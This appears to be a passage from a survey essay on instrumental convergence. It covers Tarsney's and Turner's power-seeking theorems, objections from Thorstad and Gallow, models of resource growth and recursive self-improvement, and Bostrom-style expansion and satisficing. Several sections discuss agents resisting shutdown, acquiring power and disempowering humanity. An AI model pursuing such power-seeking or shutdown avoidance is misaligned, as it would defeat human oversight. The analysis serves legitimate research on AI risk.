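The original theorems apply only to agents whose total reward is a discounted sum over the states they visit. Tarsney avoids this restriction by using decision trees, which contain choices and chance events. Every path through a tree ends in one of at least three outcomes, to which the agent may assign any utilities. Each strategy gives every outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's position determines which lotteries are available to it, and it has more power when this set is larger, in some sense of "larger" that still needs defining.

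Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with a random agent, which maximises expected utility and has a utility function drawn from a probability distribution that satisfies three conditions. First, the distribution treats all outcomes alike, so reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes doesn't change how likely the utility function is. Second, it rules out no region of possible utility functions. Third, it gives zero probability to an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If two options have the same expected utility, the agent picks between them at random.

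A way of ranking positions is *weakly* convergent if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to take the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent takes it with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

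Tarsney considers four ways in which one position might have more power than another:

| Power relation | What the stronger position offers | Strongest grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker position offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery the weaker position offers, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the weaker position's lotteries, and more | Weak |
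| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Strict |

Proposition 1 covers the case where one set of lotteries contains the other. No agent does worse with the larger set, because everything in the smaller set is still available. For some utility functions, the best lottery is one of the additional ones, and the conditions guarantee that such functions have positive probability. Agents with these functions choose the larger set, and the rest are indifferent and choose at random. A random agent is therefore more likely to take the larger set, but not certain to.

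Under interiority, every agent that cares about the outcome gains from having the larger set. Whichever lottery in the smaller set the agent likes best, the larger set contains another in which a little probability has moved from a worse outcome to a better one. The agent prefers this new lottery, which gives Proposition 2.

Proposition 3 concerns positions that offer different outcomes. Because the distribution treats outcomes alike, a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set or its relabelled copy. Adding lotteries to the copy cannot make it less attractive, but it may not make it more attractive either. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lower branch contains the upper branch's lottery and one more,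 so it has more power in the permuted sense. But the extra lottery only helps agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, who would go down without it. Agents with the opposite preference still go up, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

### Where all-purpose resources fit

Tarsney argues that these relations cover several of the classic instrumental goals. A dead agent has only one lottery available, the one that results from doing nothing. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then survival gives it at least as large a set of lotteries, and usually a larger one. Free information cannot shrink the set either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it.

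Tarsney places money, energy and computing power under interiority, since more of them may raise an agent's chance of success whatever it wants. If they always did, Proposition 2 would apply and every random agent would prefer more resources. But he calls this link more tenuous than the others, because it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that a resource helps with *any* end.

Extra resources don't help every agent, as a variation on the theorem prover with invented numbers shows. Suppose it can work on conjecture A or conjecture B. It has a 10 per cent chance of proving whichever it chooses with one machine and a 60 per cent chance with twenty, and it can leave any of them idle. The possible outcomes are a proof of A, a proof of B, and neither. An agent that wants either proof prefers twenty machines. But an agent that most wants neither conjecture proved can guarantee this by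 leaving its one machine idle, so nineteen more don't help it.

Here, twenty machines are better in the sense of inclusion but not of interiority. If no two outcomes tie, a random agent ranks "neither" first one time in three and then picks at random whether to take the machines, so it takes them five times in six overall. Interiority fails whenever the weaker position already lets the agent guarantee some outcome or rule one out, because no position can improve on certainty. Since doing nothing often guarantees some outcome, Proposition 1 probably covers ordinary resources better than Proposition 2.

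Even inclusion requires that acquiring the resource rules out no other possibility. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely satisfy this, because most or all of them involve trade-offs, such as the month the theorem prover spends obtaining machines. He defends the relations as useful idealisations, much as economists learn from infinitely repeated games even though nobody plays them.

### Gallow's charge of triviality

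The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks that some instrumental goals are convergent but that power-seeking is not one of them. He also warns that some definitions of power make its instrumental value a tautology. In a passage Tarsney quotes, Gallow supposes that we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. More power is then worth having, but only because the definition already includes its usefulness.

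Tarsney replies that Gallow's example uses a definition of power relative to the agent's own ends, whereas inclusion and interiority are not defined that way. He accepts that his propositions are elementary, but thinks they still help show what agents will risk for power. Suppose an agent must run a small risk of a bad outcome to get a chance at a more powerful position. If that position is better in the sense of interiority, every agent that cares about the outcome will accept a small enough risk, but if it is better only in the sense of inclusion, only some agents will accept any risk.

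This answers the charge of tautology, but how small is "small enough" varies widely between agents. In the example of the two conjectures, suppose that getting twenty machines carries some risk of the agent's worst outcome. An agent that values a proof of A at 1 and everything else at 0 would accept any risk below 83 per cent, since the machines raise its chance of success from 10 to 60 per cent. Another agent also values a proof of A at 1 and a proof of B at 0, but values "neither" at 0.9. Its expected utility rises only from 0.91 to 0.96, so it would refuse a risk above about 5 per cent. The machines widen both agents' options equally, so we cannot tell from that widening alone how much risk an agent would accept.

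### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that, unless we know more about the agent's goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always predict which one a random agent is likelier to choose.

His proof compares two ways of influencing a chance event, a veto and a boost. With four outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one and gives the other three equal chances, while a boost raises one outcome's chance to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. The table shows the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

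| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent will almost certainly take the veto if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please. Both assumptions are compatible with knowing nothing about *which* outcomes the agent likes, so no single ranking of the two options can be right for both. We could still calculate an average, as POWER does. But with independent, uniformly random utilities, the veto and the boost both average 0.6, which hides that each suits a different kind of agent.

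The same difficulty arises with resources. An insurance fund protects against the worst outcomes, while a research laboratory gives its owner a better chance of getting the best one. Agents with different goals may both want more resources and still disagree about which of these to buy.

Tarsney finds convergence more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for any agent, so there is no need to compare different kinds of power. Nobody is likely to have such power, but expected utility is continuous, so *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still decline to pursue it if its present prospects were already very good or if pursuing it meant giving up a great deal. Tarsney thinks convergence may have rather little predictive value in a world of many competing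 agents, where even the strongest cannot hope to control everything and seeking power rules out a quiet life.

An agent can have absolute power without taking power from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that the group will accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. Resources are different, because one agent's use of a joule or an acre normally keeps others from using it. Moving from resources to options therefore makes the result more general but removes this source of conflict, which made resource acquisition worrying in the regional model. To derive conflict from options, one must also assume that agents want incompatible things and won't give way. Tarsney thinks this assumption is plausible but leaves it for others to formalise.

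### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad gives names to the three claims he had distinguished earlier: that some things would help with a wide range of goals (*Goal Realization*), that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them (*Goal Pursuit*), and that agents would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity (*Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*).

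The trade-school example shows that the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit exists even for a single-minded agent. Trade school improves the student's position on average, but most students don't go. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank shows that the gap can also arise because an agent may have other goals.

POWER measures something close to Goal Realization. Turner and colleagues establish Goal Pursuit for optimal agents when their symmetry conditions hold and we count reward functions equally. Tarsney's propositions establish it for random agents when one position contains the other's actual lotteries, or a copy of them with room to spare. Neither set of theorems establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Tarsney's remarks on absolute power come closest, but they also need the premises that an agent has a good chance of gaining such power and that humans would lose theirs as a result.

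Thorstad argues that the shutdown results address whether an agent already pursuing something catastrophic would let us switch it off, not why it would pursue such a thing. An agent can also seek POWER, meaning a good position from which to achieve its goals, for a benign purpose such as saving the whales.

Another argument is that an agent would disempower people to keep its own options open. Thorstad reports Gallow's reply that this might close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. An example from Turner and colleagues gives this reply some support. They expect optimal policies in a room with a vase to tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it cannot be undone. But people, unlike vases, can switch the agent off, so the agent would have to weigh the options people provide against those they threaten. The theorems do not determine which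 would matter more.

Thorstad also examines an informal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit based on faulty training. In one example, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys was placed where keys were plentiful, and it collected the keys and ignored the chests. It pursued a resource well past its usefulness because it had come to value keys for their own sake. Thorstad accepts that this kind of error happens, but he notes that the systems involved are often very simple and expects broader training to make such errors rarer. Neither the example nor his expectation establishes how large the remaining errors would be in a much more capable agent.

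### Does counting goals tell us anything?

One of Thorstad's objections replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting one sheep or counting two. An agent can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and the symmetry argument implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either this is true, and we have an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. In the second case, it is a mistake to count states, both here and in the argument about shutdown.

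The objection shows how much the count depends on the way we describe the world. In the corridor example, we could split "off" into "off facing north", "off facing south" and "off facing east", and the switch would then offer more end states than the workshop. A defender can reasonably reply that some descriptions are better than others, and that facing a different way while off is a smaller difference than working at a different bench. But this reply relies on a judgement about which differences agents are likely to care about, and the symmetry argument was supposed to avoid such judgements.

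Another objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, no matter how many rearrangements of those values would have led it to do otherwise. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the road, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If he adds the options of blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is not noticeably more likely to commit one.

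The comparison works as long as something reliably produced his values. His upbringing and moral learning did, and he expects training to do much the same for an advanced AI system. A count of rearrangements is more relevant when we have no idea what process produced an agent's goals, or when that process is easy to misdirect. Turner and colleagues also deny that designers choose rewards at random, but they suspect it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

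Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or close to it. He remarks that, for anyone worried about catastrophe, even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power is far too high. That figure applies to someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, and Thorstad denies that we are in that position. Tarsney would most like to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is small and failure is costly. Calculating this requires a well-supported estimate of which goals training produces and how often, and none of these theorems provides one.

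## How an agent's skill determines the resources it will have later

How many resources an agent ends up with depends on more than whether it has a reason to acquire them. A simple equation for how its holdings change from one period to the next helps to separate the effect of its starting endowment from the effect of its skill.

### Proportional returns, diminishing returns and ceilings

Let R_t be the resources an agent holds in period t. In each period it spends some amount C_t on its final goal and invests some amount I_t in getting more. Then

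R_(t+1) = R_t − C_t + F(s, I_t)

F is the return on the investment, minus whatever the investment used up, and s is the agent's skill. A more skilled agent gets a larger return from the same investment. The theorem prover's C is the machine time it puts into the proof, and its I is the machine time it sells to customers to buy more machines. When to stop selling machine time and start searching for the proof is a separate decision, so suppose for now that the agent invests everything.

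If the return F stays proportional to the investment I, so that F = s × I, the agent's resources grow exponentially and equal R_0 × (1 + s)^t after t periods. This requires the thousandth machine to earn as much as the first.

Returns often diminish as an agent invests more. If the theorem prover serves its best-paying customers first, each new machine earns less than the one before. A simple model is F = s × I^a, where F is the return, s is the agent's skill, I is the investment and a is below 1. When a is 1/2, quadrupling the investment only doubles the return, and resources grow roughly as the square of time.

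The agent may also reach a level of resources beyond which further investment earns nothing, perhaps because its customers need only so much computing.

The pattern of returns determines how long a head start lasts. If two equally skilled agents start with 100 and 10 units and returns are proportional to resources, the first always has ten times as much as the second. With a = 1/2 and s = 1, the first has only about 1.3 times as much after 100 periods, because the poorer agent hadn't yet used its best opportunities. If both agents face the same ceiling on resources, the lead eventually disappears.

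Space settlement involves both diminishing returns and a ceiling. Bostrom points out that the speed of light limits an expanding civilisation to polynomial growth, or growth as a power of time. Only the probes at the edge find new resources, and the edge grows more slowly than the territory behind it. If resources were spread evenly through space, the civilisation would gain them at a rate proportional to t². While it spread through the flat disc of the Milky Way, the rate would be proportional to t. These rates correspond to a = 2/3 and a = 1/2.

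The expansion of the universe limits the resources an agent can ever acquire. In *Life Versus Dark Energy*, Hooper (2018) writes that every star beyond the Local Group, our own small cluster of galaxies, will become unreachable over the next 100 billion years or so. He argues that a civilisation that wanted as much usable energy as possible would therefore expand quickly and build Dyson spheres, structures that capture a star's light, around the stars it reached. The limit is therefore lower for an agent that starts late or travels slowly.

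### When a small agent overtakes a large one

In a made-up example with proportional returns, agent A starts with 100 units of resources, which grow by 2 per cent a period, while agent B starts with 10 units, which grow by 10 per cent a period.

| Period | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 122 | 26 |
| 20 | 149 | 67 |
| 30 | 181 | 174 |
| 31 | 185 | 192 |
| 50 | 269 | 1,174 |

A would seem much more formidable than the other agent if we compared their holdings at period 10, but much less formidable if we compared them at period 50. Any method of scoring the two agents has to account for this reversal.

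The time at which B catches up is

t = ln(A_0 / B_0) ÷ ln((1 + s_B) / (1 + s_A))

which comes to 30.5 periods. A's head start enters only through its logarithm, so it buys less time than one might expect. If A started with 1,000 units instead of 100, B would still pass it at about period 61. Cutting B's growth rate from 10 per cent to 6 would delay B by about as much as giving A ten times the endowment.

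A ceiling on resources can prevent B from overtaking A. If B runs out of opportunities at 150 units, it stops growing in period 29, when A already has 178 units and is still growing. If the same ceiling applies to both, A reaches it in period 21 and B in period 29. They are level from then on, so B's skill affects only how soon it reaches the ceiling.

A rival can have a similar effect. Suppose B can earn 10 per cent only on certain good sites, and A buys all of them at the start. A is too unskilled to earn more than 2 per cent on them, but B, despite its skill, can earn only 2 per cent on the poor sites that are left. Both then grow at the same rate, so A keeps its ten-to-one lead permanently. Bostrom makes the same point about space, where competitors may already have secured everything within reach of an agent that starts late.

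A would profit more from lending to B than from buying up the sites. If A left B the good sites and lent B all of its own resources at 6 per cent, A would have 609 units at period 31 instead of 185. B would keep the other 4 per cent and would pass A at period 17, sooner than it would without the loan. Whether A should lend therefore depends on what it expects B to do once B is the stronger of the two.

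### Investing in skill

So far s has been a fixed number, but an agent can also invest in raising it. The theorem prover, for example, could use its improved search program to find further improvements. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the gains from this process returns on cognitive reinvestment. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow.

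An agent that invests in skill can turn diminishing returns on its resources into increasing ones, but only if the investment raises its skill by enough. Suppose that the return in each period is proportional to skill multiplied by R^a, where R is the agent's resources, and that skill grows in proportion to R^b. The return is then proportional to R^(a + b). If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the sum is 0.9, and each doubling of R takes longer than the last. If b is 0.3 instead, the sum is 1.1, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

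Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons. With k at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on how much it returns. An agent that improves by rewriting its own software may finish a round in hours, whereas one that needs a new chip factory must wait years.

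One view is that k for machine intelligence is well below 1. Most search problems are exponentially large, so an agent that puts effort w into improving itself might get back only log(w). With w = 1,000, the first round returns 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding this to the original effort raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an intelligence fizzle.

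The economist Robin Hanson debated the subject with Yudkowsky for years. Yudkowsky attributes to him the view that k is slightly above 1, though Hanson hadn't confirmed this. The world economy has long reinvested its gains and grown roughly exponentially. On this view, there is no reason to expect a different pattern when some of the workers are AIs. Any single AI would contribute only a tiny part of the progress in computer science, so it would depend mostly on others' improvements. Growth would speed up gradually, but Hanson still predicts an economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year.

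Yudkowsky expects k to be well above 1. People invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. He considers researchers who take 18 months to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe these numbers, but he thinks research should go considerably faster if researchers can use its results to think faster. This seems right, but faster thinking does not speed up a factory or a physical experiment, so the gain could be much smaller than in this calculation.

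The historical evidence Yudkowsky collects is mixed. Giving a chess program exponentially more computing power produces only linear gains in its rating. But programmers have also improved the algorithms. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700, and a later program reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing speed. Human evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which is evidence against steeply diminishing returns, at least for natural selection. But in many sciences, exponentially more research may be producing about the same amount of progress each year. Yudkowsky concludes that no single growth law covers all these cases and that we need a model of the causes behind each curve.

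Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about whether one agent could keep its improvements to itself. Suppose in the example that A copies B's methods at period 10. A then has 122 units and B has 26, both grow by 10 per cent per period, and A stays nearly five times as rich forever. B overtakes A only if it can keep its methods to itself for long enough. Yudkowsky observes that ideas cross borders, and that this is partly why China was growing faster than Australia. As a counterexample, he gives chimpanzees, which fell further and further behind our ancestors because they could not acquire any of our ancestors' genetic improvements.

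AI projects could resemble either case. Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that their designs were too different for them to share many improvements, and that the leaders would keep secrets. He admitted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing, which moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view. He still expected one project to pull ahead, mainly because he expected very large returns. If a discovery made its owner all-powerful within five seconds, nobody else would be likely to find it in time, and the owner would have no reason to sell it. The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the assumption about returns, which he and Hanson disagreed about from the start.

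An agent might also need other agents to improve itself. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (2017)*, an economic model of a paperclip-making AI, assumes that the AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals. One specialist might study how to turn steel into clips, and another how to take resources from people. This fits the economic case for division of labour, but as with human employees, a specialist that is good at acquiring resources may not hand them over to its employer.

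### Estimates from AI research

AI companies now use their own systems for research, so economists can try to estimate the returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stayed fixed. They express each link in the process as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. They multiply the elasticities around this loop and add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. If the total, which plays the same role as a + b above, is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself, and if it is less than 1, growth slows down.

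To quantify the condition, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. They also estimate that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. So if one extra point raises research effort by 15 per cent, efficiency eventually rises by 15 per cent too, which adds about one more point, and the cycle repeats. The threshold is therefore about a 15 per cent increase in research effort per point.

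Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, each point leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so the process dies away. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A true gain of only twofold would give about 4 per cent a point.

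This apparently comfortable margin depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when one counts every stage of training. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which puts 9 per cent above it. Other evidence pushes the threshold up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, with a lower return on each unit of it.

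The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the true figure has been rising. If the first eight points had each added 3 per cent and the last eight had each added 15, the total increase would still have been almost fourfold, but the loop would now be at the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair, as the calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining which side of the threshold we are on.

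Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, of which AI can improve only one. If the two parts use equal resources at first, cutting one part's use to almost nothing can at most double the efficiency of the whole. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient. The researchers expect such limits to produce growth spurts, periods of acceleration that end when the easy improvements run out. Shortages of data, computing power for experiments or human judgement could also end a spurt.

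*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, since several observers think that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that METR put the cost of human labour at around $2,500 for each further 1 per cent improvement. Six AI models then worked on a highly optimised version from March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. By METR's figures, the same money spent on human labour would have produced an improvement of about 4 per cent. METR stresses that its cost estimate is very uncertain, and anyone would find it hard to improve a task that experts have already improved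 dozens of times.

An AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because it is easy to check whether a program runs faster. This possibility means that s in the resource equation has at least two parts. An agent's skill at improving itself could rise steeply while its skill at earning money, or at dealing with suppliers and regulators, hardly changed.

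Money provides a second loop. More capable systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, which make the next systems more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if the algorithms never improved. They think it is clearly under way inside individual companies, but they expect the effects of overall economic growth to be slower. They note, however, that investors rather than customers supply most of the money AI companies spend. Like A when it lends to B, investors give resources to the agent they expect to grow, so a company with credible prospects can gain resources before its products have earned anything.

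### From a small start to other galaxies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced the term "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds this threshold if a wise singleton that had them could go on to settle and rebuild a large part of the reachable universe, even from a small start. A singleton is an agent, or a closely coordinated group, with no serious rivals. It counts as wise if it is patient and careful to avoid catastrophes that would permanently ruin its prospects.

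In the example of A and B, running costs alone can create a threshold. Suppose that each agent must pay 1 unit at the end of every period to keep going. B's 10 units earn exactly 1, so B stays at 10 forever. If B starts with 9 units, it runs out in period 25. If it starts with 11, it grows slowly at first but passes A in period 55. A more skilled B, with 20 per cent growth, would need only a little over 5 units at the start to grow.

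For an agent well above the threshold, a small endowment mainly causes delay. At 10 per cent growth per period, an agent that starts with a tenth as much is about 24 periods behind, which hardly matters if it has millions of periods left. This is why Bostrom's threshold concerns capabilities and not the size of the initial stock. He thought the threshold was probably quite low, because an agent that can use simple tools to make better ones does not need advanced technology to start with.

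Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, examined the later stages of such a process. They argue that humanity could probably launch probes at distant galaxies in the foreseeable future, given better automation, probes that copy themselves, and Dyson spheres. The launches would require roughly 8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in the six hours of the title. That is a small amount of energy for the owner of a Dyson sphere, but humanity would take about 13 billion years to use as much at its present rate. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the project as relatively simple for a civilisation that already spans the stars, and an agent with a laptop would have to acquire far more resources before the estimate applied to it.

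As with Bostrom's von Neumann probes, self-copying reduces the resources the sender needs at the start. If every probe builds two more, 37 rounds of copying produce over 100 billion probes, about as many as there are stars in the Milky Way. This estimate assumes a technology that does not exist, since nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe (2026)*, a blog post, accepts that the launches are feasible and need not take much energy, but raises the question of what the probes should do. The answer affects whether the sender has gained any resources. A probe in a galaxy millions of light years away cannot send anything home for millions of years, so its holdings serve the sender's goal only if the probe and all its descendants still share that goal.

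Bostrom's threshold is defined for an agent that faces no opposition, so an agent that meets it might still fail in a world with governments and competing agents. The obstacles that Armstrong and Sandberg analyse, such as slowing down on arrival and collisions with particles in space, are also natural ones. They do consider other civilisations, and calculate that if settlement is this easy, beings from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. We see no sign of them. This may be because intelligent life is extremely rare, but settlement may also be harder than Armstrong and Sandberg think, so the lack of any sign is some evidence against their assumptions.

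Patience matters because the returns take so long to arrive. Bostrom includes it in the threshold, while Armstrong and Sandberg ask what we could do "should we want to". Suppose a probe uses 1 unit of resources now and brings in 1,000 units a million years later. An agent that discounts the future by more than about 0.0007 per cent a year would not launch it. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom explains why a more patient agent need not eventually lose interest, even though it can gain resources only polynomially while its discounting is exponential. Seen from today, discounting shrinks the value of the resources used in a launch 100 million years from now by the same factor as it shrinks the value of the gain, so distance in time alone does not make the later launch less worthwhile than the first.

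## When acquiring more resources stops being worthwhile

The claim that more resources help with almost any goal rests on a simple inequality. Let F(R) be the set of plans an agent can carry out with resources R, and let V(R) be the value of the best plan in that set. Now give the agent a larger stock, R′, which contains everything in R and something more. It can still carry out every plan in F(R), because it can leave the extra items unused. F(R′) therefore contains F(R), and

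V(R′) ≥ V(R)

But this compares an agent that already holds R with one that already holds R′. An agent that holds R and wants R′ has to acquire the difference, which takes time and uses up some of R. Acquiring it may also damage something the agent's goal depends on, or provoke others into resisting.

Even free resources can harm an agent if others can see them. Bostrom notes that the formal models in which information never has negative value assume that other agents cannot see what the agent knows. Likewise, a theorem prover running on a thousand machines may attract thieves and regulators who would have ignored one running on a laptop, and they may still be interested after it switches off 999 of the machines.

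### A stopping rule

Of these costs, time is the easiest to calculate. The model below and its numbers are an original illustration, not a published result. An agent's resources grow at a continuous rate g, which depends on its skill. At a moment of its choosing, it spends everything on its final goal and gets utility U(R). It discounts future utility at a rate δ, so a plan to wait t years is worth

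e^(−δt) × U(R_t)

Waiting slightly longer increases the agent's resources at the rate g. This increases its utility at the rate g × ε, where ε is the elasticity of utility, the percentage by which utility rises when resources rise by 1 per cent. Waiting also costs the agent δ in discounting. It should therefore go on acquiring while

g × ε(R) > δ, where ε(R) = R × U′(R) / U(R)

If ε falls as resources grow, the agent should stop when the two sides are equal.

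Suppose U(R) = R/(R + 100), so utility rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The elasticity is 100/(R + 100). With growth of 10 per cent and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the two sides are equal when R + 100 = 500, so the agent stops at 400 units, with a utility of 0.8. The table shows what each stopping point is worth to an agent that starts with 100 units.

| Units when it stops | Years of waiting | Utility when it spends | Value at the start |
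|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 13.9 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 900 | 22.0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 1,900 | 29.4 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

For this utility function, the stopping point is 100 × (g/δ − 1). The endowment doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent that starts with 10 units also aims for 400 but takes longer to get there. An agent that can grow its resources by 20 per cent a year stops at 900 units, while one that can manage only 2 per cent spends what it has immediately, so we should expect more capable agents to accumulate more before they stop, even when their goals are identical.

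The risk of provoking other agents, by contrast, lowers the amount worth acquiring. If accumulation carries a 3 per cent chance each year that rivals will take everything, the agent should add 3 percentage points to its annual discount rate. This lowers the target from 400 units to 100, so an agent that starts with 100 has no reason to accumulate more.

Some unbounded utility functions give no stopping point. If U(R) = R, the elasticity is always 1, and the agent keeps acquiring for as long as growth exceeds the discount rate. If U(R) = √R, the elasticity is always 1/2, so 10 per cent growth in resources raises utility by about 5 per cent, which always exceeds a 2 per cent discount rate. U(R) = ln(1 + R) is also unbounded, but its elasticity keeps falling, and the agent stops at about 142 units, sooner than in the bounded example.

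Without discounting, even the agent with bounded utility never stops acquiring resources, because waiting always adds a little utility. It never spends those resources, and so never achieves its goal, unless it has a deadline or some other reason to spend.

Growth can also slow. Resources that grow as the cube of time, like those of a civilisation spreading evenly through space, have a growth rate of 3/t. This rate falls below 2 per cent after 150 years, when even the agent with U(R) = R would stop acquiring more. Bostrom's patient coloniser avoids this because it can judge each probe separately, without postponing everything else it wants to do.

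### Satiable goals and short deadlines

The bounded agent in the example stops fairly soon because 100 units are enough to get it halfway to its maximum. If the 100 in the formula were 100 galaxies, it would stop at 400 galaxies. We therefore learn little from knowing that an agent's utility has an upper limit until we also know how many resources it needs to get near that limit.

Bostrom argues that an agent that maximises expected utility could want unlimited resources even if its goal were as modest as "make 32 paperclips". Once it had made the paperclips, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing that mattered to its goal.

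This condition matters because even a tiny risk can outweigh the benefit of more resources when that benefit is also tiny. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure it has succeeded, and each round of checks cuts the remaining doubt by a factor of ten. The first round adds 0.0009 to its probability of success, the second adds 0.00009, and the third adds 0.000009. If getting the equipment for each round carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident that destroys the paperclips, the agent should stop after two rounds.

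Bostrom thinks that the effort needed to acquire more resources may become tiny too. In his example, a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to work out better uses for the planet's own resources and to build stronger defences around it. He argues that, with self-copying probes, this expansion might continue indefinitely despite steeply diminishing returns. His argument seems sound for an agent that has no rivals and can expand with almost no effort, but it is much less convincing for one that has to pay for electricity and answer to a regulator.

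Bostrom also lists reasons why such an agent might not develop a technology, and most of them apply equally to resources. The agent may have no use for the technology, or developing it may take more resources than it is worth. The agent may value abstaining for its own sake, or have promised to abstain. If it doubts its own long-term stability, it may also avoid creating things that would be dangerous if it became unstable, just as a government with similar doubts might refuse to stockpile weapons.

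One could instead build an agent that doesn't maximise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1956 proposed agents that "satisfice", carrying out any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. A satisficer that is 99.9 per cent sure of its 32 paperclips can stop there if its threshold is 99 per cent. However, its goal doesn't require it to choose a modest plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a plan to build a powerful maximiser to do the job would also pass the threshold.

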